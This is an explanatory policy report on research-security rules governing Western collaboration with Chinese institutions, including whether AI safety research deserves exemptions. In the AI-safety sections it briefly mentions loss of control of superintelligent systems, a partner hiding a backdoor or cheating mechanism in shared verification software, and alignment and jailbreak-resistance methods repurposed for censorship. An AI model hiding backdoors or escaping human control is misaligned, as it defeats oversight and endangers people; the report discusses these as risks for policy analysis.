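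British and Dutch reviewers would have more discretion to stop it. A British university with UKRI money has to assess whether the partner is suitable, and Zhejiang Lab's links to state surveillance could justify a refusal. A Dutch university could also refuse because the research would likely be used against Chinese citizens, since knowledge security includes unethical use of research. Neither country has a rule that makes refusal automatic. In 2020 two Amsterdam universities began a close collaboration with the telecoms company Huawei despite government warnings, according to DutchNews.nl.

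A change of funder can turn a doubtful project into a forbidden one. If the defence company CETC supported the American researchers through an institute on the Entity List, NSF's ban would disqualify them. If a Chinese police bureau paid for the detector, British officials could require an export licence and would have to refuse it if they found a clear risk of internal repression. Funding from a Western charity would avoid both problems, but the detector could be used against dissidents just as easily.

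The data would also be a problem, because real conversations contain names, illnesses and confessions, and European and British privacy law restricts sending them to China. The team could write artificial conversations instead, which would protect the original users but not the people whom a retrained detector might later monitor. A safer project would leave out the shared software and use published policies to compare how the two countries' companies define fraud.

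### Approvals on the Chinese side

The Chinese partner may also need permission, which a foreign university can't obtain on its behalf. Under China's data laws, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. For personal information, it may need either an assessment or a standard contract. In March 2024 the Chinese internet regulator exempted data generated in academic cooperation if it includes no personal information or important data. The interpretability paper should qualify for this exemption, but real chatbot conversations from Zhejiang Lab would not.

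Chinese rules on software flaws affect the secret test. Since 2021 China has banned people from sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers found a new weakness in a Chinese router, they could not lawfully write it into a question and send it to their British colleagues. The British researchers might also be reluctant to send such a question to Shanghai, because a manufacturer in China that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the government within two days.

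China also controls technology exports. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its restricted catalogue, including speech recognition and software that interprets what a user means. The Chinese half of the misuse detector might therefore need a licence from the commerce authorities before it could be sent abroad from Hangzhou. If a foreign journal requires data from research funded by the Chinese government, the authors must first submit the data to their own institution.

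These approvals can affect a project's timetable more than whether it goes ahead. The foreign team should ask at the start which ones the partner needs and who will apply, and should not make plans that depend on Chinese data until permission is granted.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Even a project with every approval may have to meet a conference's own conditions to publish there. In spring 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced a rule that effectively banned submissions from organisations under US sanctions, including Huawei and the chip maker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The sanctions database NeurIPS referred to contained dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

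NeurIPS reversed the decision four days after the apparent ban came to light. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that NeurIPS apologised and said it had meant to refer only to a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes the replacement wording, which welcomes submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals". The conference's handbook still states that the NeurIPS Foundation is under US jurisdiction and must comply with American sanctions and trade restrictions.

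The dispute continued after the correction. The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend and called for a boycott, and some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reports that the association also called for an open and cooperative academic environment in its statement.

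The companies named in these reports were the rule's main targets, but the boycott could affect anyone who depended on Chinese travel funding. A safety researcher at Peking University, which is on neither list in the table above, might have had an acceptable paper but no way to pay for the trip. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled this year's conference to open in Sydney on 6 December, with further venues in Atlanta and Paris. American sanctions law still applies to the conference in Australia because an American foundation runs it.

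## Should AI safety research be treated differently from other AI research?

American AI safety researchers write more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China overtook Britain as their main foreign partner in 2017, although a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

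The case for giving joint AI safety projects lighter rules depends on four claims all being true: an AI accident can harm every country, each side gains when the other's systems are safer, safety methods add little to military or police power, and joint work achieves things that separate publication can't. A project that addresses a shared danger may still be a poor candidate for lighter rules if the partner could use the method for censorship, or if the two teams could achieve as much by publishing their own results.

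### Harm that crosses borders

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that misuse or a malfunction in one country can cause harm anywhere. It updates a 2025 list of research priorities and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Huawei. It also notes that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that a notorious accident in one place can turn the public against AI elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the danger that people lose control of an AI system far more capable than they are. Such a system would threaten everyone, whichever country had built it.

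But many of the harms that safety researchers study don't cross borders. The Singapore priorities include chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and AI agents too unreliable for businesses to adopt. A chatbot that encourages a teenager in Chengdu to stop eating is a serious problem, but it doesn't endanger anyone in Canada unless Canadians use it too. The claim about shared harm therefore supports special treatment for work on pandemics, attacks on computer networks and loss of control, but gives little support for treating the rest of the field differently. Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues reply that the possible harm is great enough to justify precautions even for people who think the danger probably isn't real.

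### When a rival becomes safer

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans benefited because a rogue Soviet officer became less able to start a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to AI because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share a method that prevents it.

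The same devices also illustrate the main objection. American officials refused to share them with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. If Chinese commanders trusted their AI systems more, they might put AI into more weapons, including AI systems that were safer than before but still unreliable.

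The objection is stronger for methods that make AI systems more reliable than for tests that reveal their dangers. An army has more reason to deploy a drone if a technique makes it follow orders more reliably, whereas a developer has reason to hold back a model if a test shows it giving out instructions for a biological weapon.

A government could also exploit its rival's interest in safety. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations warns in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that Beijing may use safety talks to extract concessions and close the gap in AI. He would hold narrow talks while tightening export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel", in which neither country makes its own safety measures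 depend on a concession from the other. McGuire's worry applies much more to negotiations between governments than to university papers, because academic researchers can't offer chip exports as a concession.

### Methods that serve a censor

The claim that safety methods add little to military or police power is the weakest of the four. RAND gives several counterexamples. Developers often train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and the technique works just as well if the raters prefer Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train that ability. Interpretability research has inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases, and such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

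Two alignment researchers, Ball and Hackemann (2026), make the human-rights version of this objection in *Position*. They argue that alignment methods will serve whatever values their user chooses, and that Chinese companies already use them for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

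A developer can use the same methods to train a model to refuse questions about bombs and questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A joint project that stops users from tricking a model into answering could therefore make censorship harder to evade, even if every example in the project was about bombs.

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, and they consider the objection that governments can censor AI in other ways. China, for example, blocks Western chatbots, and Chinese companies didn't need foreign co-authors for every filter they now use. A reviewer should therefore ask how much a particular project would add to a government's ability to censor. Basic refusal training would add almost nothing, but a new method of stopping users from getting around restrictions could add a good deal. On military and economic competition, RAND similarly argues that Chinese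 researchers will probably discover most American insights themselves, but that a lead of even a few months could matter.

### What colleagues learn from each other

Some AI safety research needs people from both the United States and China. If American engineers alone designed a device to check that both countries were obeying an AI treaty, Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust it. Testing how safely a model behaves in many languages requires people who know those languages and cultures well.

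Working together also builds relationships that governments may need later. According to RAND, contact between experts helped the United States share its nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on governing AI has grown even though the two governments aren't coordinating their policies. In March 2026, for instance, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI. The Pentagon put Fudan on its Section 1286 list four months later. Such meetings are a good reason to protect discussion between researchers, but they don't show that the participants need to share code.

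Nuclear scientists from the two countries went much further. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn from the United States, which led in all of them. As director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Hecker led an exchange between the two countries' laboratories in the 1990s that aimed to help keep Chinese weapons secure. According to a history published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, the Americans taught methods of accounting for nuclear material and verifying arms control. American visitors saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, and what they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs.

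The visitors picked up militarily useful knowledge that had little to do with keeping weapons secure, and they couldn't have learned as much from journals. This is an argument both for joint work and against it. A Chinese researcher who spends six months in a Western AI laboratory could likewise learn how its staff choose training data or fix failing experiments, which published papers seldom explain. Calling the visit safety research wouldn't change what the researcher learned. The laboratory would learn from its guest too, but if it were well ahead, it would probably give away more than it gained.

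Publishing safety research is often enough for other countries to use it. The United States gave the Soviet Union a finished design for its nuclear safety devices, without any joint research. Rendall and colleagues accept that one country could work on AI safety alone and then share its solutions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) relays an observation that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests are converging with American and British ones and use some of the same methods. If the laboratory's staff learned those methods from published papers, a joint project would have added little.

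### Which areas are safer?

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of technical safety work instead of judging the whole field at once. For each, they ask whether cooperation would:

- advance the most capable AI systems in the world
- help a rival to catch up
- reveal sensitive information about something else, such as a country's computer networks
- give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

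| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

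Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for reporting one. They rank safest because writing them draws on what all parties already know and doesn't require access to anyone's AI system. The main danger is that a government or company uses the process to promote a standard that favors its own interests.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. This rarely improves the system, but designing a device to do the checking may require detailed knowledge of a country's chips, and one side could hide a way to cheat in the device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

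Evaluations are riskier because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the methods they use can also improve models. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers now build step-by-step reasoning into some models. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also expose secrets, though tests for biased answers usually don't. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, carries the most risk because a partner can use it for almost anything.

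These ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' own judgements, and they compare risks without weighing them against benefits. Bucknall and colleagues say that cooperation on evaluations and infrastructure is harder, but not that rivals should avoid it. They don't rate interpretability. The Singapore priorities cite their paper in support of research in "areas of mutual interest", but this is weak corroboration because Bucknall, Bengio and others worked on both documents.

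Human rights are a larger omission. All four criteria concern what a rival state might gain or damage, so a project could score "minimal" on each and still help police persecute people in their own country. For example, one verification method in the paper attaches a record of origin to media to show whether AI produced it. Depending on what the record contained, police might also use it to identify who filmed a protest.

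### The label and the partner

An exemption would also give researchers a reason to call their work safety research, and often they could do so honestly. Casper and colleagues count reliable AI agents among their safety priorities, and they call progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A team that stops an AI sales agent from making mistakes is working on that priority and also building a better product. A team that makes a crowd-tracking system more accurate could argue that fewer innocent people will be arrested. Officials would then have to judge each project's likely use, which an exemption is supposed to spare them from doing.

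Collaboration on a harmless subject can still benefit a partner linked to human-rights abuses. Zhejiang Lab, for example, works with the company that built the Xinjiang police's main surveillance platform. If a well-known foreign university joined the lab to write a guide to reporting AI incidents, the guide itself might not help the police, but the lab could use the university's name to attract staff, money and further partners, including for its other work. A joint centre bearing both names would add a great deal to the lab's standing, while a scientist attending a large meeting with someone from the lab would add very little. A list of safe subjects can't account for these effects, so any exemption would still need a check on the partner's human-rights record.

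### Four ways to write the rule

Governments could apply the same rules to AI safety projects as to other AI research, publish a list of permitted safety subjects, grant waivers case by case, or let teams exchange only what they publish openly.

In one project, researchers develop an interpretability method that finds where a model stores its knowledge of a subject and lets a developer remove it. The developer could delete instructions for growing a dangerous virus, or everything the model knows about Tiananmen Square. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, recognises both possibilities. The other project is a secret set of questions that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

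| Design | Interpretability method | Secret weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Depends on the partner and the funder | The same, and the team may need an export licence |
| Permitted subjects | Depends on whether the list covers editing a model as well as examining it | Would have to stay off the list |
| Case-by-case waivers | Hard to justify if another partner could do the work | Possible for a particular model, but the team may still need a licence |
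| Open publication only | Works well, though censors can read the paper too | The teams can exchange only scores and general methods |

Giving safety research no exemption is the simplest design, and it means nobody gains by relabelling a project as safety work. But it produces some odd results. Under NSF's planned ban, an American professor couldn't use a grant to draft an incident-reporting standard with a colleague at Beihang, although such work is among the safest kinds of cooperation. The same professor could build a misuse detector with Zhejiang Lab, unless the lab is on one of NSF's twelve lists.

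A list of permitted subjects would fix the first problem. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes something similar for research in general. It would sort work by security risk, rule out collaboration in the top category, and have professional societies, subject experts, research security officers and government liaisons discuss where each kind of work belongs. This would give researchers something more definite than vague federal advice.

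For AI safety, however, whole subjects are too broad. "Evaluations" covers both a test for biased answers and the secret weapons test, and "interpretability" covers both looking inside a model and changing what it knows. A workable list would instead name activities, such as drafting an incident standard or developing a verification tool in public. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds the useful criterion that cooperation should be able to survive political shocks. If the United States put a Chinese partner on a restricted list halfway through a project, both sides could keep using a finished standard, but they might have to close a shared laboratory.

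Case-by-case review can consider the partner, the method and the people involved. Issues in Science and Technology's *Balancing Research Security and Openness* argues for precise, legally fair reviews of this kind rather than general suspicion. But reviews take time, and a waiver from a funding rule wouldn't replace an export licence.

Export licensing can already delay safety tests that involve no Chinese partner, because American rules can treat showing controlled information to any foreign colleague as an export. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that confidential results from testing AI models for biological weapons risks may fall under these rules, and that permission can take a month or more when companies want to finish testing in weeks. They think the controls may increase the danger of biological weapons, but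 they propose exempting only approved organisations. They also suggest that the exemption might cover only foreigners from "low-risk jurisdictions", which would almost certainly exclude China.

Exchange through open publication suits the interpretability method, because each team can read, criticise and extend the other's work without sharing a laboratory or unpublished code. Open publication doesn't protect anyone from censorship, however, since a censor can use a published method as easily as a private one. It is also close to useless for the secret test, because publishing the questions would defeat their purpose.

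The best approach is probably to publish most research openly, keep a short list of permitted activities covering written standards and openly developed verification tools, and check the partner's human-rights record every time. Secret weapons tests need their own licences and shouldn't get a general exemption.

### Could safety work get a waiver under the SIRA Act?

If Congress passed the SIRA Act, a federally funded safety team would need a waiver to work with a listed partner. The bill allows waivers only for national security or for a clearly defined purpose that the team couldn't reasonably achieve without that partner.

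The interpretability method would almost certainly fail the second test, because anyone can download a suitable model and many unlisted groups, including some at Tsinghua, have the skills to study it.

The case is stronger for research on verification, because a device that Chinese experts haven't helped to design may be useless for an agreement with China. But an agency head could reasonably ask why those experts had to come from a listed institution. The team would have to show, for example, that only the listed partner makes the chips the device has to work on.

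A secret test could meet the standard most easily if the listed partner had built the model. Suppose Zhipu AI, which is on the Entity List, were about to release a powerful model for anyone to download, and an American team wanted to test beforehand whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The test would have a clear purpose, and only Zhipu could give access before the release. Waiting for the public version would be a poor alternative, because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it.

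So the waiver might favour the kinds of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. They judge a project by how much harm it could do, while the bill's waiver depends on how badly the team needs its partner. Drafting an incident standard with a listed university would be very safe, but the team could rarely show that it needed that university.

To grant a waiver on national security grounds, the agency head would have to find it necessary, not merely helpful, but wouldn't need proof that no other partner was suitable. A team could argue that Americans are safer if Zhipu discovers a dangerous flaw before release. An official could respond that the test would teach Zhipu how to get more out of its model. The bill sets no deadline for the decision, so Zhipu might release the model before the team got an answer.

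## Do the rules prevent harm, and what do they cost?

The rules have made universities more careful and have ended some collaborations with China, but none of the main studies measures how much harm this has prevented. There is better, though patchy, evidence that the rules have created extra work for academics, caused fear among scientists of Chinese descent and reduced the output of some American medical researchers.

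People on both sides of the debate tend to treat complying with the rules, ending ties and preventing harm as the same thing. A university complies by, for instance, disclosing foreign money and screening its partners. A tie ends when a joint project, post or grant stops. The rules prevent harm only if they deny an army, police force or intelligence service something it would have used against somebody.

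If the invented university that screened 1,000 partnerships refused all 116 that its check flagged, an auditor would find full compliance and a newspaper could report 116 broken ties, but the university would have prevented at most 18 harms. If six of the 18 partners then found equally good help in another country, that maximum would fall to 12, or about one for every ten broken ties.

Wonkhe's *Are we reducing research security risk, or just shifting it around?* calls this displacement of risk the "waterbed effect". Research managers from Europe and beyond have complained that differing national rules cause duplication and confusion, and leave gaps that hostile states can use. Nobody seems to know how often a refused partner finds a collaborator elsewhere, so any count of broken ties is an upper limit on the harm prevented.

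### Papers with Chinese defence laboratories

The most detailed evidence for stricter American rules is about research ties, and comes from a study by Stoff and colleagues of joint papers with China's official defence laboratories. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute had already published a guide to China's state laboratories in 2022 that helps identify which ones do defence work. Stoff and colleagues listed more than 200 candidate laboratories and searched a publications database for papers with at least one American author and at least one Chinese author from these laboratories. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, because two people on such a paper may never have dealt with each other.

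Stoff and colleagues ended up with 1,793 papers, 313 of which credited US federal funding. The grants named in those 313 papers were worth $943.5 million, nearly 72% of it from NSF. That total includes grant money that wasn't spent on the joint work, since a large grant can support dozens of papers, only one of which has a Chinese co-author. Stoff and colleagues consider the total too low because they couldn't find the value of every grant. They are probably right about the missing grants, but the total is still a poor measure of how much public money went into work with defence laboratories.

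Stoff and colleagues' finding about the trend is more useful. They expected to find fewer joint papers by 2024, because federal agencies had been warning universities about China since around 2019 and many universities had set up research security offices. They found only a modest fall that year, and by July 2025 the year's count was on course to match 2024's. They conclude that neither universities nor agencies have effective policies.

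That is fair criticism of the rules of the time, which mostly required disclosure and training. These papers can't show whether the newer bans work, because the Pentagon's ban came too late to affect most of them and NSF's is not yet in force.

A few researchers also co-wrote a large share of the papers. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, co-wrote 56 of the 313 federally funded papers, most of them through one senior professor's partnership with a group at Central South University. The partnership seems to have begun before 2010. Officials who want to reduce the national total could start there.

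Stoff and colleagues did not try to measure what the Chinese laboratories gained. They write that any further inquiry into these collaborations should assess the damage to national security or compliance with grant terms. They come closest to showing harm when they discuss radar. Some of the American-funded papers dealt with civilian uses such as car radar, while the Chinese partners were also studying how to jam and deceive radar. This is a plausible route to military harm, but confirming it would require showing that the joint work taught the Chinese engineers something they couldn't have learned from other people's papers.

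The House Select Committee on China has counted papers in a similar way for individual agencies. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse* found about 1,400 papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that credited Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. Its *Containment Breach* (2025) put the equivalent figure for the Energy Department at about 4,350. In both cases, roughly half of the papers involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base, a much broader category than official defence laboratories. Most Chinese universities have some link to the defence industry, so a high share was likely from the start.

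### The Select Committee's case for the SIRA Act

On 13 October 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, defended the SIRA Act in the committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research*. It answers the objections that tighter rules would damage academic freedom, hold back innovation and create too much paperwork, and that universities can police themselves. Besides the bill, it supports closer monitoring of grants after they are awarded, common standards across government and rewards for universities that adopt strong safeguards. It also calls for agencies to suspend or bar more offenders from federal funding.

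With the report, Moolenaar released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general. They cover researchers who hid Chinese posts, salaries or membership of talent programmes, in some cases across several years, grants and universities. The committee argues that some of these violations were more than administrative failings. That seems right, because someone who leaves a foreign salary off several grant applications is probably doing so deliberately.

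The records are evidence about compliance with NSF's existing requirement that researchers disclose such ties, so they mainly support better enforcement, including the monitoring and suspensions that the committee recommends. They are weaker support for the SIRA Act, which would also ban collaborations that researchers had openly declared. A researcher who lied to NSF about a post in China could also lie about a listed co-author. Because the cases come from investigations, they can't show how common concealment is among the people NSF funds.

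The committee also complained about universities that receive NSF money to improve research security through the SECURE programme, which requires them to strengthen their own screening. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Moolenaar told NSF that several of these universities, including the University of Washington and Texas A&M, may have broken their contracts and export control rules. Stoff and colleagues had found 49 papers that Texas A&M researchers had written with Chinese defence laboratories since 2019. The claim is embarrassing because these universities are supposed to help others manage such risks, but it remains an allegation of non-compliance.

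NASA's experience is a better guide to what a ban might do. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011, bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China without specific authorisation. The House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) identified hundreds of examples of NASA-linked research involving Chinese institutions, some with ties to the defence industry. These may not all be violations, because the amendment covers bilateral work and many papers have authors from several countries. But after 15 years of a near-total ban, the committee was still asking for better enforcement. The SIRA Act could also be hard to enforce.

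### The universities' reply

COGR, an association of American research universities, has criticised the defence laboratory study. It points out that co-authorship has general weaknesses as evidence, and that about two years of the papers were published before NSPM-33, the January 2021 memorandum whose effects the study was meant to judge.

The point about dates explains much of the total but does little to explain why the numbers barely fell in 2024. COGR argues more convincingly that universities and agencies have only recently begun to apply many of the measures. If so, the effects should start to appear in papers from 2026 and 2027.

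COGR also points to the authors' disclosed interests. One author is a lead investigator for the Select Committee, and another used to work on a subcontract for Argus, a research security tool that NSF is paying for. The study doesn't mention Argus when it calls for better analysis. These ties don't make the counts wrong, since others can repeat the search, but they do mean the study isn't independent confirmation of the committee's own reports.

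The universities' case is also incomplete. COGR shows that co-authorship is poor evidence of harm, but that doesn't show that collaboration is safe, because a professor could pass on valuable knowledge during a month's visit that never led to a paper.

### Looking for prevented harm

To show that a rule prevented harm, evidence would have to identify something a foreign state wanted, and show that the state was about to get it and that the rule stopped the transfer. A few cases come near this standard. The University of Bath's *Why Trusted Research Matters Now* (2025) describes one from a collection that Coventry University published in February 2025. An overseas partner pressed a British university to share controlled research data, and the university urgently reviewed its obligations under export control law. The law gave staff a reason to stop and check when they were under pressure to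 share. The case doesn't show how often this happens or what the partner would have done with the data.

In the spring of 2026, NSF found ineligible users on a programme that gives researchers access to supercomputers and closed their accounts. The House Select Committee on China said that this showed "that strong oversight works" (*Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing*, 2026). The closures removed people who shouldn't have had access, but they don't show whether those people were using the supercomputers for anything harmful.

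The most serious official claim of harm, or at least attempted harm, is MI5's September 2026 alert about certain projects. Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that Chinese intelligence had secretly funded them. The alert suggests that ordinary checks can miss a funder that hides behind a respectable name, but it doesn't show that a stricter list would have caught this one earlier, since officials have to know about a funder before they can list it.

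Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. If a security service privately warns a university and the project ends, neither has much reason to publish the details. The public record may therefore omit successes as well as failures.

All of this evidence concerns national security, and none of it addresses whether the rules have spared anyone in China from surveillance or detention. iFlytek's history is a reason to expect only modest benefits. Four years after MIT ended its relationship with the speech-technology company, iFlytek signed a contract with the Shanghai institute SAIRI. There was some value in MIT no longer lending its name and expertise, but the company still found partners.

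### Time, fear and lost research

The simplest burden is time. Digital Science surveyed 380 academics and university staff in 70 countries. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics’ time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024), 45% spent more time on research security than five years earlier, and 58% expected to spend more in five years' time. The survey averaged fewer than six people per country, which is too few to compare countries, and it doesn't show how much extra time people spent.

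In September 2026 Times Higher Education reported a British study that found tighter security can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration. Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li of the University of Manchester led the project, with funding from UKRI and support from Universities UK's international arm. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes their plan to use publication records to find British academics who work with foreign colleagues, send them a large survey and interview some of them at length. This design suits a question about behaviour because it reaches academics who could lose collaborations.

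However, a chilling effect can also prevent harm. Suppose two British engineers read the guidance and each drop a Chinese partner. One was studying crop disease with a plant scientist, and the other was unknowingly helping a missile laboratory. Both would say in a survey that security concerns had put them off. To separate the loss from the success, researchers would have to examine the abandoned projects.

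Joint US-Chinese research in critical technologies has declined since its 2019 peak, and *Why research security is back on policy agendas* (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 2025) describes international collaboration as "showing signs of strain". Security rules are only one possible cause. The pandemic stopped most travel to China for nearly three years, while governments put much more money into AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at home.

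In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating grant holders over undisclosed foreign ties, mostly with China. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China with others who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. Both groups experienced the same pandemic and general decline in travel, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the investigations from those disruptions. After the investigations began, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when the study took citations into account. The decline was greatest in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on work with China.

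This is the best evidence that enforcement can cause a country to lose good research. But it concerns investigations of individuals in medicine, and a list of forbidden institutions might do less damage because researchers can see in advance what it covers.

Much of the fear was among scientists of Chinese descent. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 of them who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, around the time the Justice Department ended its China Initiative in early 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even half those figures would be a serious problem for a country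 that recruits so many of its scientists from China. Thinking about leaving also does harm if it leads professors to choose safer or smaller projects.

Avoiding federal grants also weakens security, because scientists without them aren't subject to federal disclosure rules and the government then knows less about the people it was worried about.

Chinese reactions have been hostile but have so far added little evidence. In late July 2026, three weeks after NSF announced its plan, state media criticized the Pentagon's newly expanded Section 1286 list. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reported a demand that Washington drop its restrictions, but a demand doesn't show what harm they have done. The NeurIPS boycott did cost Chinese scientists travel money.

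### Are the national systems working?

Most official assessments examine whether universities have policies and how good the support services are. In the Netherlands, Dialogic's sector survey found institutions putting their policies into practice, which is evidence of compliance, while NOS reported hundreds of failed collaborations and job applications, which is evidence of the effect on academic ties. Neither source shows how many of those collaborations and applications would have led to harm. The Dutch government therefore knows that its system has an effect, but not whether it is stopping the right projects.

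Britain knows less about the effects of its own measures. In March, UK Government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) described the growth and early impact of the team, which ministers set up in 2021 because academics wanted clear advice. The team will always find it easier to count the questions it has answered than the harms it has averted. Similarly, Keiser's (2026) testimony for NSF before the Select Committee in July stressed the agency's close work with its inspector general, law enforcement and the intelligence agencies, which is evidence of activity rather than of harm averted.

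British officials also commissioned Manchester Institute of Innovation Research (2026) to study how people in seven European countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and France, perceive the threats and how governments and universities there respond. Such a comparison can describe other countries' systems, but it can't show which works best because nobody has a common measure of success.

Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (September 2026) argues that the openness on which British universities thrive also exposes them to theft and misuse by foreign states. It calls for a "more systemic approach". A university that checks each partner separately can easily miss a pattern across the country, such as one institute paying for work at several universities. One example was the China General Technology Research Institute, which MI5 named that same month.

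The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has gone furthest in calling for change. Its report *China and the UK economy*, published on 2 November 2026, is mainly about trade. The MPs criticise the government for resuming close relations with China without publishing a strategy, and describe its decisions as reactive, inconsistent and opaque. On research, they want ministers to give the security system more resources to stop sensitive technology and data reaching China.

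The MPs believe that a better-resourced system would let British universities build lucrative links with China without compromising national security, Times Higher Education reported. That makes sense if the problem is that checks are slow or shallow. With more staff, the university that flagged 116 partnerships could investigate them all and keep most of the 98 harmless ones. But extra staff would do little when nobody can identify a partner's real funder.

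Money also affects the universities' judgement. Times Higher Education's *UK universities ‘driven into China’s arms’ by funding woes* (2026) reported calls from MPs and research managers for tougher measures and more resources after the MI5 alert. A university that is short of money has reason to accept a generous Chinese partner and to save on the staff who would check it. Tougher rules could limit which partners it accepts, but without more funding it would still have reason to cut those staff.

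The Commons committee also recommends that the government combine threat assessments with cost-benefit analysis when making decisions about China. Few governments have done this openly for research. Ministers would have to estimate, however roughly, the harm a rule prevents and compare it with the projects and people the rule drives away.

### Stronger or more vulnerable?

*Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, a November 2026 publication from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, presents the views of experts who disagreed about whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in science. A single project can make America both stronger and more vulnerable. For example, an American materials scientist may learn a new way to make heat-resistant alloys from a Chinese colleague, who takes home a method that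 helps a missile maker.

How much a restriction protects, and what Americans lose by it, depends heavily on which laboratory is ahead. An American laboratory has more to lose by sharing when it leads. If the Chinese laboratory leads, a ban may protect very little and cut Americans off from better work. Because China is now strong in so many fields, its laboratories lead much more often than they did when Reagan signed NSDD-189 in 1985. A fixed list of institutions does not reflect who leads in each field, because the same university can be ahead in metallurgy and behind in medicine.

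People also disagree about how to act when there is little evidence. Someone who fears a war over Taiwan may think that one useful contribution to a hypersonic weapon outweighs a thousand lost papers, while the head of a cancer laboratory may want proof of harm before losing a good colleague. Better data on what Chinese partners did with joint work might settle that disagreement, at least for particular fields, but better data on co-authorship wouldn't.

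On present evidence, the case for refusing to work with official defence laboratories is strong even without proof of past harm, because their stated purpose is to develop military technology and few civilian projects need them. The case for banning work with whole universities is weaker, because a ban would end many more collaborations and its supporters haven't shown that it would prevent proportionately more harm.

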